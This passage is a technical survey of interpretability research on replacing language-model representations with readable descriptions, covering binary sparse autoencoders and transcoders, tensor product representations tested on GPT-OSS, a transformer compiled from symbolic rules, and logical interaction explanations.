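Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder's output as a message and count its bits. If L features out of D are active and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

L × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where log₂ D is the cost of naming one feature. Their example is a published autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength. The total is 1,405 bits per token, of which about 950 name the features and 455 give the strengths. Because the order of the features carries no information, the counting rule for codebooks reduces the 950 to about 648. The strengths therefore make up roughly a third to two fifths of the message.

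The 7 bits are an assumption (8-bit rounding without a sign), so the true share could be smaller. One can find the precision a dictionary needs by rounding the strengths more and more coarsely until the reconstruction gets noticeably worse. Ayonrinde and colleagues found that about 5 bits were enough for images of handwritten digits. Rounding to that precision changed the squared error by about 0.0001, compared with a target error of 0.0150.

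Strengths are also hard to interpret. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature that fires inside Python documentation strings when it is strong. In the weakest 30% of its activations, it fires in all sorts of text unrelated to code. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would confidently give it a name that misses much of what it does. Training may use exact strengths, especially weak ones, to store information that no feature's name covers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, add that a full explanation must account for a feature's strength as well as its presence, or else claim that the strength doesn't matter.

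Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more specific problem with top-k autoencoders, which keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, so most of the variance in the hidden states lies along a single direction. A top-k autoencoder limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so it can rebuild this direction from many different sets of features, as long as their other components cancel. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in an autoencoder trained from a different random start. Adding a penalty on the features' total strength raised the share of these top features that recurred from 6 to 95 percent, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

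### The cost of replacement with strengths included

Replacing hidden states does some damage even when the features keep their strengths, and that damage is the baseline for judging on-off features. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a loss of 2.94 for Google's original Gemma 2 2B model, 3.05 with Google's autoencoder in place at a middle layer, and 12.44 with that layer ablated. This gives the autoencoder a loss-recovered score of 0.99, but the added loss of 0.11 still raises perplexity by about 12 percent.

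Variance explained can overstate an autoencoder's quality even more. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along the dominant direction, and the autoencoders missed a third of the variance in the remaining directions. When Delisle and Tan passed the dominant direction around the autoencoder as a separate number, replacing the hidden states did up to 44 percent less damage to the model, though this lets a small amount of information bypass the autoencoder.

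*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports an exception, in which writing its reconstructions back into the model lowered the loss by 0.206, even when the method chose the layer using only the model's own top prediction. This may be a useful way to improve predictions, but the lower loss is odd evidence that the features faithfully describe the original computation, because it means the model's behavior changed noticeably.

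### Setting every surviving value to 1

Quirke and colleagues make a small change to the top-k autoencoder:

ŷ = D · Binarise(TopK(E x + b)) + b′

Here Binarise turns every positive number into 1 and everything else into 0. If four features have strengths of 2.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.4 and k is 2, an ordinary top-k autoencoder passes on (2.1, 0, 0, 1.4) and the binary one passes on (1, 0, 0, 1). The output is a plain sum of fixed vectors, much as in the codebook models of Tamkin and colleagues, although those models were trained with the codes inside and here the language model stays frozen. Because Binarise has no usable gradient, Quirke and colleagues substitute the slope of an S-shaped curve, as Cho and colleagues do in their binary autoencoder.

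Most of the experiments use transcoders instead of autoencoders. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and tries to predict its output, so its features describe what the MLP computes. The version used here also has a skip connection, an extra matrix W that sends the input x directly to the output:

ŷ = D · Binarise(TopK(E x + b)) + W x + b′

Earlier work found that the skip connection improves reconstruction without making the features less readable. But the connection also lets continuous information bypass the binary features, and the residual stream carries the rest of the hidden state around the MLP. Replacing an MLP with a binary skip-transcoder is therefore a much less demanding test than replacing a hidden state with a list of on-off features.

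Quirke and colleagues used two language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B. For the smaller one, they trained binary and continuous versions at each of several values of k between 16 and 128, and repeated each run with three random seeds. For the larger one, they used only one seed, with k = 32.

To measure readability, they sampled 100 features from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 generated an explanation of each feature from 40 passages in which it fired, then used the explanation to classify 50 new passages with the feature and 50 random ones without it. In a second test, called fuzzing, the model predicted whether the feature fires on a highlighted token. The score is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of real cases found, and has a maximum of 1.

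### More readable features and a worse copy

Binary coders explained less variance than continuous ones and added more loss when patched into the model, but their features were more readable on average. In the smaller model, binary features matched or beat continuous ones on the fuzzing test at every layer and every k.

This advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires, and continuous features scored slightly higher. In the binary transcoder for layer 9, the most frequent feature had no discernible meaning and fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10 percent. A few such features can dominate a weighted average. Suppose 99 features each fire on one token in a thousand and score 0.9, and one fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90, but the weighted average is 0.57.

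The example also shows that a weighted score based on 100 features per layer depends heavily on whether the sample includes one of the very frequent features. This may be why the results differed for the larger model, where binary features scored 0.88 against 0.78 on fuzzing without weights, and 0.80 against 0.66 with them. The paper bases its negative conclusion on the smaller model, which has more seeds, but the only evidence on scale favors binary features.

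The scores overstate how reliably a feature detects its concept. One binary feature got a perfect score as a detector of the word "search" and its relatives, but it failed to fire on several instances of "search" in the same passages. Random counterexamples seldom contain the word, so the test couldn't detect these misses. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found the same weakness in ordinary autoencoders. Eight features scored above 0.9 for readability but zero for sensitivity, which measures whether a feature fires on new passages generated to activate it. For three of the eight, the zero may be due to how the generated passages began.

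Quirke and colleagues also ran sparse probing, which trains simple classifiers to recognise known concepts from a few features. The table gives the scores for the smaller model. The Gumbel version splits the features into k groups, keeps the strongest in each, and trains with a smooth approximation to random sampling. Fine-tuning adjusts a transcoder to bring the patched model's predictions closer to the original's.

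| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, Gumbel | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

According to the paper's text, binary transcoders do worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards, but in the table they do worse only at layer 0, both before and after fine-tuning. With three seeds, the differences at layers 0 and 9 before fine-tuning are each only about two standard errors, but after fine-tuning the binary version leads at layer 9 by more than four standard errors.

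Binary features can work well for probing but poorly as replacements for hidden states, because a frozen model can't adapt to them as a probe can. In *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations*, Asghari, Ram and Sinha (2026) trained small networks in which a classifier takes a top-k code directly as input. On 73 classification tasks, setting the k retained values to 1 lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. So when everything downstream can adapt, knowing which features are active is nearly enough to classify an input.

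### Whether unreadable information only moves

Quirke and colleagues suspect that binarisation moves unreadable information instead of removing it, so that what the continuous coder stored in weak activations ends up in the very frequent binary features. They conclude from this, though they say they can't prove it, that trying to decompose hidden states fully into readable parts is misguided if features with several unrelated meanings are unavoidable.

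Weak activations disappeared and frequent, unreadable features appeared, but the experiments didn't test whether the frequent features carry what the weak activations had carried. The frequent features could have other causes. Some of the coders had many dead features, and the binary autoencoders lost nearly all their features when trained with Adam, the standard optimiser, so they had to be trained with a different one. With fewer working features to share the activations, each one has to fire more often.

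Frequent features may also reflect something real in the model. Sun and Stolfo (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that some frequent features of ordinary autoencoders track a token's position, its part of speech or the first letter of the next word. When they removed the directions that the frequent features span and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, few new frequent features appeared. The same test on binary coders would help separate the explanations. If frequent features came back along new directions, that would favour displacement. If they didn't, the original features would more likely belong to particular directions in the hidden state.

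A more direct test would isolate the part of a continuous coder's output that comes from its weakest activations, and check whether a binary coder's frequent features predict that part better than its rarer features do. Another test would penalise frequent features while training a binary coder. If the displacement explanation is right, the penalty should either raise the loss or make the rarer features harder to read. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes a penalty that prevented frequent features in a large set of continuous coders from Google. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the set, which includes skip-transcoders for every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

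There is also some evidence against the broader claim that mixtures of meanings are unavoidable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) show mathematically that if a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of sparse features, larger autoencoders should recover more of that set. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the features found with a dictionary of 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries, which went up to 131,000. This suggests that many features are stable units, but the theory gives each one a graded strength, so it doesn't support making them binary.

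### Penalising entropy over a batch

The binary autoencoder of Cho and colleagues comes closest to the penalty test, because its training discourages frequent and overlapping features. It has no fixed k. Any feature above a threshold of zero is on, and the loss for a batch of 512 hidden states is

reconstruction error + α Σ (−pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) + α Σ |covariance of features i and j|

where pᵢ is the fraction of the batch in which feature i is on, and α is 10⁻⁷. The entropy term is 0.07 for a feature that is on 1 percent of the time, 0.5 for one that is on half the time, and zero for one that is always on. The covariance term discourages features from switching on together, so that their separate entropies add up to roughly the entropy of the whole code.

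The method works well when the features in the data are themselves on or off. Cho and colleagues made artificial vectors by summing a random subset of r fixed directions, so each vector contains r bits of information. The autoencoder's estimate was close to r with the two penalties and well above r without them.

On real hidden states, the results are less clear. In layer 11 of Llama 3.2-1B, the binary autoencoder had 3,882 features with a readability score above zero, and an ordinary top-k autoencoder had 2,540. But the top-k version had a higher average score (0.44 against 0.36), as it did in all five layers tested across two models. In layer 5, it also had a larger number of readable features. Cho and colleagues suggest that the binary features include complex ones that are hard to put into words.

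These numbers can't settle the displacement question, because the evaluation ranks each feature's importance to a token by how surprising its value is. A feature that is on half the time is never very surprising, so the ranking mostly leaves out the kind of feature that caused trouble for Quirke and colleagues.

Cho and colleagues see no significant loss of information from rounding, but the top-k autoencoder had lower reconstruction error in all five layers, and half as much in layer 5. Storing only the positions of the bits that differ from their usual value shrank the data to about 1 percent of its original size. The rebuilt hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.82 with the originals, depending on the layer, which corresponds to angles of about 35 to 47 degrees. Cho and colleagues didn't run the model on these states, but errors of that size would probably damage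 its output considerably.

### A few levels instead of two

A compromise is to keep the strengths but allow only a few levels. Cho and colleagues do this by grouping several binary features and reading them as one binary number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With two bits, a feature can have a strength of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1. In layer 11, the reconstruction error fell from 0.0110 with one bit to 0.0077 with two, 0.0070 with three and 0.0066 with four, so three quarters of the improvement came from the second bit. The number of readable features fell from 3,882 with one bit to 2,951 with two and 2,029 with four, while the average readability score rose slightly. Cho and colleagues think that using one bit splits a continuous quantity into several features, and that extra bits merge them.

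Features probably differ in how many levels they need. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero, which leaves circuits simple enough to trace by hand. They then forced every unit in a circuit to take one of two values, chosen separately for each unit. Many circuits still did their task, but the results were noisy, and some units that the researchers understood well were hard to reduce to two values. One unit had three meaningful values, for positions outside any list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Other units' values grew steadily through the text so that attention would favour recent tokens. Quirke and colleagues suggest mixing binary and continuous features, ideally in proportions determined by the data.

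## Replacing a model's representations with symbolic structures

A list of active features, whether graded or on-off, leaves out how the features relate to each other. It can record that a sentence involves cats, dogs and chasing, but not which animal chases the other. Adding up word vectors has the same limitation. If "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1) and "chase" is (0, 2), the sum is (4, 5) for both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

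A network has to record which item occupies which position, as well as which items are present. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. It arises wherever order matters, as in 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". A network could solve it by using one vector for "cats" as a subject and an unrelated one for "cats" as an object. But with 50,000 words and 20 positions, that would take a million vectors, and nothing learned about "cats" as a subject would carry over to "cats" as an object.

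In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) test the simpler hypothesis that ordinary neural networks learn, without being designed to, vectors that a fixed formula can build from word vectors and position vectors. They check this with a replacement test in which the readable description is symbolic, a set of items in named positions.

### Tensor product representations

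Paul Smolensky, who co-wrote the paper, introduced the formula in the late 1980s. It pairs each item (the filler) with a position (the role) and gives each of them a vector. The tensor product is a grid that contains every number in the filler's vector multiplied by every number in the role's vector.

Take the vectors above for "cats" and "dogs", and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). With a bar between the rows of each grid, and leaving out the verb, which would need a role of its own, "cats chase dogs" becomes

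cats ⊗ subject = [1, 1 | 2, 2]

dogs ⊗ object = [3, −3 | 1, −1]

sum = [4, −2 | 3, 1]

Swapping the animals gives [4, 2 | 3, −1], so the two sentences now have different codes.

One can also recover the items from the sum. Taking the dot product of each row with (0.5, 0.5) gives the subject. The first row gives 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2, so the result is (1, 2), the vector for "cats". This works because (0.5, 0.5) has a dot product of 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role, which cancels "dogs". Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

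A hidden state isn't a grid, and its coordinates are arbitrary, so the full formula has one more step:

h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the filler and role vectors of each pair. The matrix W maps the numbers in the summed grid, (4, −2, 3, 1) in the example, to a vector with as many entries as the model's hidden states, and it can rotate and stretch them in the process. The offset b is the same for every input. The resulting vector can look as disorderly as any other hidden state.

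The form is nevertheless very restrictive. If the roles are positions counted from the left, any such representation of lists of letters must satisfy

TPR(QMZ) − TPR(QS) + TPR(VS) = TPR(VMZ)

where TPR stands for tensor product representation. The vector for QMZ is the sum of a part for Q in first place, a part for M in second, a part for Z in third, and b. Subtracting QS and adding VS removes Q from first place and puts V there, while the two parts for S cancel. So changing the first letter from Q to V has to shift the vector by exactly the same amount in every list. A neural network has no such obligation, since it could in principle put the vector for each list anywhere. There are about 309 million six-letter lists, and the formula has to place all of them using 26 letter vectors, 6 position vectors, W and b.

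### Lists of letters

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. They start with a trained network and freeze it. They decide which fillers and roles each input contains, then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. Finally, they feed the formula's vectors for new inputs into the rest of the network. The score, approximation accuracy, is the share of inputs for which the network still produces the entire correct output.

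The first experiments used small networks that copied a list of one to six letters, reversed it, or interleaved it by taking letters alternately from the start and the end. In each network, an encoder turned the list into vectors and a decoder wrote the answer from them. The four architectures were a multilayer perceptron, a GRU (a type of recurrent network), a standard transformer, and a "bottleneck" transformer whose decoder could see only the vector at the first position. That vector had to represent the whole list, whereas a standard transformer has a vector for every letter, so each may need to hold only one letter and its position.

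They trained ten networks for each of the 12 combinations of task and architecture, and all of the networks did their task almost perfectly. They then tried five role schemes on each network.

| Role scheme | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 |
| Right to left | third from last | 6 |
| Two-directional | one letter before, two after | 21 |
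| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No order | present | 1 |

With two-directional roles, the lowest average accuracy was 0.973, for bottleneck transformers trained to reverse lists. All the other combinations averaged more than 0.99. The scheme with no order did badly everywhere. Left-to-right roles generally suited the networks that copied and right-to-left roles those that reversed, while neither worked well for most of the networks that interleaved. The two-directional scheme contains both of the one-directional ones, so it can't do worse than they do. But it also beat the neighbour scheme in every combination, although the latter has about 35 times as many roles and therefore many more numbers to adjust. (Neighbour roles can't always tell apart lists with repeated letters, which explains some of the gap.)

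As a check, McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. The scheme with no order now approximated all four architectures at least reasonably well, as one would expect if DISCOVER picks up order mainly where a network uses it. But the fit was looser than before, and the best scheme for the standard transformer reached only 0.871.

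### Sentences stored in a period

In a language model, it's less obvious which token's vector to examine for a whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the final period because its vector is the first that can contain information about the complete sentence.

They tested seven models, from the older GPT-2-XL to Google's Gemma-3-27b, at five depths each. The texts were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and complex sentences with subordinate clauses or passives. For each kind of text, they trained a separate reader, a six-layer transformer, to reproduce the text word for word from the period's vector. The readers correctly reproduced all of the simple sentences, typically more than 85 percent of the lists, and typically more than half of the complex sentences.

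When McCoy and colleagues gave the same reader vectors from the formula instead, it was still always right on the simple sentences and did about as well as before on the lists. On complex sentences, two-directional roles worked much better than roles based on grammar. This remained true even when the researchers trained new readers to parse the sentence, so periods seem to preserve mainly word order.

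The reader often did better on the formula's vectors than on the real ones, even though it had been trained on the real ones. For complex sentences at the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues think that the model's vectors only approximate the symbolic structure, that the reader learned to rely on that structure anyway, and that the formula supplies a cleaner version of it.

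That is plausible, but the formula starts from the correct words and positions, so it can restore details that are blurred in the model's own vector. An improvement is a sign that the replacement isn't a faithful copy, as with the sparse autoencoder reconstructions that lowered a model's loss.

In a companion paper, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted the formula to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". It explained more than 90 percent of the variance for three models built to turn whole sentences into vectors. For the period vectors of three language models, they report only that it explained more than 60 percent, so it could have missed nearly 40 percent. They suggest that the fit is looser because these models were not trained to represent sentences in their period vectors.

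All the sentences had the same template, so three words determined each vector completely. The variance the formula misses is therefore unlikely to be random noise. It must come either from effects of particular word combinations, which a sum of separate pairs can't express, or from imperfect fitting.

Zhang and McCoy also used the fitted formula to construct sparse autoencoders with one feature for each pair, such as "actor as subject". These explained 98 to 99 percent of the variance for the three language models. The autoencoders compute the strength of each feature from the real hidden state, whereas the formula treats each pair as either present or absent. Much of what the symbolic description leaves out is therefore probably the strengths of the features, as it was for on-off features.

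### Replacing the input in GPT-OSS

The period experiments can't show whether a language model uses the structure, because a different network read the representations. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on GPT-OSS-20b itself, using more than 3,000 GPU hours.

The experiments used six tasks. In arithmetic, the model solved expressions such as 7 + −6 * 3. In syllogisms, it picked the first valid conclusion from a list of four. In code execution, it predicted the output of a short Python program that defines two functions and two lists, then applies one of the functions to one of the lists. The other three tasks were making an active sentence passive, changing a past-tense sentence to the present tense, and turning a statement into a yes-or-no question. The original model scored 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on the passive task and above 0.96 on the other four.

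The experiment replaced the model's vector with one from the formula for every token of the problem, at all 25 layers. The instructions and worked examples at the start of the prompt kept their original vectors. The model then wrote its answer as usual, computing new vectors for each word.

The most successful scheme assumes that each token's vector stores that token and all earlier ones. Each role then specifies the position of the stored word and the position of the token whose vector stores it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, stored at the verb", "The" in a similar role, and "helped" itself. The positions are specific to the task, and in the Python task one is "second element of the list y".

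This scheme did best in all six tasks. Its average accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below the model's own, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Schemes in which each token stored only itself generally did worse, which suggests that tokens accumulate information about what came before. On the three grammar tasks, however, two-directional roles that ignored grammar were nearly as good.

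The score measures whether the answer is correct, not whether it matches the original model's answer. The difference hardly matters on tasks where the model is almost always right. But it gets a quarter of the syllogisms wrong, so two versions with equal scores could be wrong on different problems.

The test also leaves much of the computation to the original network. The formula adds up separate contributions from the numbers and operators in an expression and has no term for an intermediate result such as −6 × 3 = −18. If GPT-OSS had already computed that product while reading the problem, the replacement would probably have erased it. Since accuracy barely fell, the model can apparently compute the answer from the stored numbers once it starts writing. The experiment is therefore much more evidence about how the model stores a problem than about how it solves one.

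### Editing one symbol at a time

If a vector is a sum of pairs, it should be possible to change one pair without affecting the others. McCoy and colleagues change the last letter of QMZ to U by taking the network's own vector, subtracting the formula's part for Z in third place and adding its part for U in third place. The result keeps everything else in the original vector, including whatever the formula fails to capture. A successful edit is therefore evidence about the network's own vectors, which replacing the whole vector can't provide.

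These edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks and nearly as well as the reader allowed in the period vectors. In GPT-OSS, 31 kinds of edit were tested on 100 examples each, and the output changed as predicted in 90.3 percent of cases on average. One kind, which worked 97.8 percent of the time, includes changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 * −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Changing which Python function the program called worked 95 percent of the time.

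They could also move a word by editing its role. After an edit to "The economists stopped the polite tourists", GPT-OSS responded as if the economists were the polite ones. Such moves worked 98 percent of the time for adjectives, 96 percent for relative clauses and 89 percent for prepositional phrases.

Each of these edits changed the vectors of all the tokens that should contain a trace of the word. Editing only the word's own vector worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but much less well for moving a word. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly in the word's own vector, and to spread information about structure over the tokens that follow.

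Because two-directional roles had done nearly as well on grammar, McCoy and colleagues checked whether these edits changed grammatical positions or just places in the word order. They compared two moves of the word "popular":

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

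In both, "popular" moves from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical change is different. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence should work on the other. Here, the matching edits always worked and the swapped ones never did. The separation was less clean with relative clauses, where swapped edits worked 39 and 61 percent of the time in the worst case. GPT-OSS evidently represents grammatical position, but linear position seems to explain part of the effect in some sentences.

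### New combinations of words and roles

None of these results rules out the brute-force solution, in which "cats" as a subject and "cats" as an object have unrelated vectors. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can fit this solution by learning a separate vector for every pair. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building a network that used random, unrelated vectors for each pair, which DISCOVER still approximated well.

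McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some pairs, for example by leaving out every list with A in first place, and then tested it on inputs that contained those pairs. This test distinguishes the two possibilities. If pairs had unrelated vectors, the other pairs would give no information about the vector for A in first place, and one could at best assign the leftover letters to the leftover places at random. With n missing pairs, a random assignment has a 1 in n! chance of being right, or 1 in 24 for four pairs. DISCOVER failed this test completely on the network with random vectors, as expected.

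It mostly succeeded on real networks. When more pairs were missing, accuracy was well above chance in all the letter networks except the standard transformer that interleaved, in the period vectors of all seven language models, and in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks.

The success on period vectors depended on an extra penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs, which makes pairs share dimensions. In the runs used to set the penalty's strength, accuracy with five missing pairs rose from zero without it to between 0.86 and 0.90 with it. Using the penalty seems legitimate, since it can't create a pattern that the vectors lack, and the final tests used different pairs. But the need for it means that a good fit on familiar inputs is very weak evidence that the fitted formula is systematic.

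Arithmetic was the exception. With two missing pairs, where chance is 0.5, accuracy in the tuning runs was 0.08 without the penalty and 0.43 with it. The model may treat numbers partly as continuous quantities instead of as symbols in slots. Or it may simply have had little to learn from, because there are only ten digits and the experiment withheld three of them from each position.

The positive results seem to conflict with the fact that neural networks are known to be bad at handling familiar words in unfamiliar positions. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic vectors only for combinations that occur in their training. Their test is compatible with this because they withheld pairs when fitting the formula but not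 when training the networks.

### What the replacement leaves open

The experimenters supply the roles. For GPT-OSS, they wrote a separate parsing procedure for each task, based on what they knew about arithmetic, logic, Python and grammar. DISCOVER as used here can therefore confirm a guess about a model's structure, but it can't find a structure that nobody has thought of. McCoy and colleagues reply that they did this on purpose, because they wanted to find out how networks encode structure, and that is easier to study when it is fairly clear what the networks have to encode. They also note that a 2020 version of the method learns the roles by itself, and that choosing the roles doesn't guarantee success, since reasonable schemes often fail.

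The number of roles can't explain the general pattern of which schemes do best, although it might explain the narrow differences on grammar. Schemes with more roles have more numbers to adjust, and in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks, the best scheme had the most roles. But for lists of nouns, 12 two-directional roles beat 301 roles based on the preceding word, and in the Python task, a scheme with 99 roles slightly outperformed one with 1,329.

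The domains are small. Only 13,718 arithmetic problems of the kind used are possible, and 10,718 of them were used to fit the formula. The sentences come from templates with short word lists, and a simple program could do all six tasks perfectly. Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks were applied to ordinary running text, so the two sets of accuracy figures aren't comparable. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect that broader text will require a method that finds the roles automatically.

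Keeping the original vectors for the instructions is a smaller concern, because these vectors are the same in every prompt for a given task and would be trivial to reproduce. Still, the experiment provides no evidence about how the model represents its instructions.

A person can read only part of the replacement. The list of pairs is discrete, symbolic and easy to understand, and it fully determines the vectors that go into the model. But the formula turns the list into vectors with a learned matrix W for each layer, and for GPT-OSS each matrix contains 14.4 million numbers with no individual meaning.

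Most importantly, success shows that a structure is sufficient, not that the model contains all of it. If a network stored only positions counted from the left, two-directional roles would fit it equally well, because the formula could ignore the positions counted from the right. McCoy and colleagues accept this and claim only that some structure of this type fits, so they didn't test which parts of a scheme could be removed before accuracy fell. They also can't tell which way of binding a network uses, because the main alternatives to tensor products are special cases of their formula.

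They also do not claim that networks compute tensor products. They compare their work to describing a finished feather without explaining how feathers grow. They treat the imperfect scores as part of the finding and favour Smolensky's 1988 view that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but realise them only approximately. The average of 90.3 percent for edits fits that view well. It would also fit a model that uses symbolic structure alongside something the formula misses, and the unexplained variance in the period vectors makes that a real possibility.

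### A transformer built from symbolic rules

One can also start from the symbols and build a transformer that processes them. Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) did this in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In their main case, the prompt shows "B C V D E" turning into "D E V B C", followed by a new string, "F G V J K L". The right continuation is "J K L V F G". Because the symbols are meaningless, the network has to infer that the strings on either side of V swap places.

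Smolensky and colleagues wrote a program for this as a sequence of rules, each with a condition and an action. Every token has a set of variables, including its symbol, its position and its field, which is the slot in the pattern it belongs to. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, and each vector used in that part stands for one value. A compiler then turns each rule into one attention layer.

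One rule is that identical symbols belong to the same field. Attention compares a query from one token with keys from others and passes on a value from the token that matches. For this rule, the query and the key both contain the token's symbol, and the value contains its field. The D in the example's answer therefore matches the D in the example's question and receives that token's field label.

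Once such rules have labelled the whole prompt, other rules generate the answer. Suppose the network has just written J, the first symbol of its field. A rule finds J in the new string and copies the next symbol, K, then copies L the same way. L completes the field, so another rule looks up which field came next in the example's answer. It was V, so the network writes V.

Every weight in this transformer has a known purpose, and only symbols pass from layer to layer. The transformer therefore meets the most demanding standard of replacement, which DISCOVER isn't designed to meet. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their rule language is Turing-complete, so it can express any computation a computer can perform.

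They stress that they are showing what transformers can compute, not what transformers learn. Unlike ordinary language models, their network has no MLPs, its attention selects exactly one token instead of blending several, and one of its rules passes information from a later token back to an earlier one, which GPT-style models can't do.

Their own training experiments suggest that ordinary training leads to a different solution. A small GPT-style transformer that they trained from scratch on tasks of this kind got 99.97 percent of new prompts right when the symbols were familiar, but 0.7 percent when the slots contained symbols that had appeared in training only in simple copying exercises. GPT-4, trained on ordinary text, completed 75 of 100 prompts correctly in September 2024, the best result among the 12 language models they tried.

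## Explaining outputs with a few logical interactions

McCoy and colleagues looked for symbols in a model's hidden states, whereas Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University looks for them in how a network's output changes when parts of the input are masked. This doesn't require access to the network's internals. The group has developed the approach in more than 20 papers and often calls the resulting patterns symbolic concepts. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) applied it to a language model in *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled*. In their example, "he is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together push the model towards the word "beginner".

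### AND and OR interactions

The method explains one prediction at a time. Researchers choose some of the prompt's words as units, and mask a unit by replacing its embedding with a neutral vector. They run the model on every combination of masked and visible units and record a score v for each, usually the log odds of the predicted word, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the word's probability.

An AND interaction measures what a set of words contributes only when all of them are visible. For a set S containing |S| words, it is

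I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, and v(T) is the score when only the words in T are visible.

Suppose a model scores how positive the phrase "not good" is. The score is 0 with both words masked, −0.2 with only "not" visible, 2.0 with only "good" visible, and −1.5 with both. The interaction is then

−1.5 − (−0.2) − 2.0 + 0 = −3.3

The two words' separate scores add up to 1.8, but the phrase scores −1.5. The interaction is the difference, −3.3. The formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it to measure what a coalition gains beyond the gains of its smaller groups.

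An OR interaction contributes its effect if at least one of its words is visible. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a movie that is "boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to signal a bad review. If the score is −2 with either word or both, ANDs need three terms, −2 for each word and a correction of +2 for the pair. A single OR of −2 gives the same scores. The formula for an OR interaction is the AND formula with masked and visible words swapped and the sign reversed.

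Allowing both kinds can shorten an explanation, but the explanation is then no longer unique. Each column below reproduces all four scores for "not good".

| Effect | ANDs only | ORs only | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.2 | −3.5 | −2.2 |
| "good" | 2.0 | −1.3 | 0 |
| "not" AND "good" | −3.3 | – | −1.3 |
| "not" OR "good" | – | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Total, ignoring signs | 5.5 | 8.1 | 5.5 |

The group chooses the explanation with the smallest total, assuming that the simplest explanation is usually the most faithful. Here that rules out the explanation that uses only ORs, but the other two tie, even though "good" has an effect of 2.0 in one and none in the other.

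The same ambiguity appears in real models. Chen and colleagues extracted interactions twice from one BERT model for the same sentence, starting the optimisation from different values each time. The 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped by only 21 percent, so it is hard to regard either list as the set of concepts the model uses.

### What is guaranteed and what is found

The interactions together reproduce the network's score on every masked version of the input, a property the group calls universal matching. In the example, −0.2 + 2.0 − 3.3 = −1.5. Any function has this property, even a table of random numbers. Ten units give 1,024 scores and, counting the empty set, 1,024 AND interactions, so computing the interactions only rewrites the scores in another form. Universal matching is therefore no evidence that a network works with symbols. The empirical finding is that nearly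 all the interactions are close to zero.

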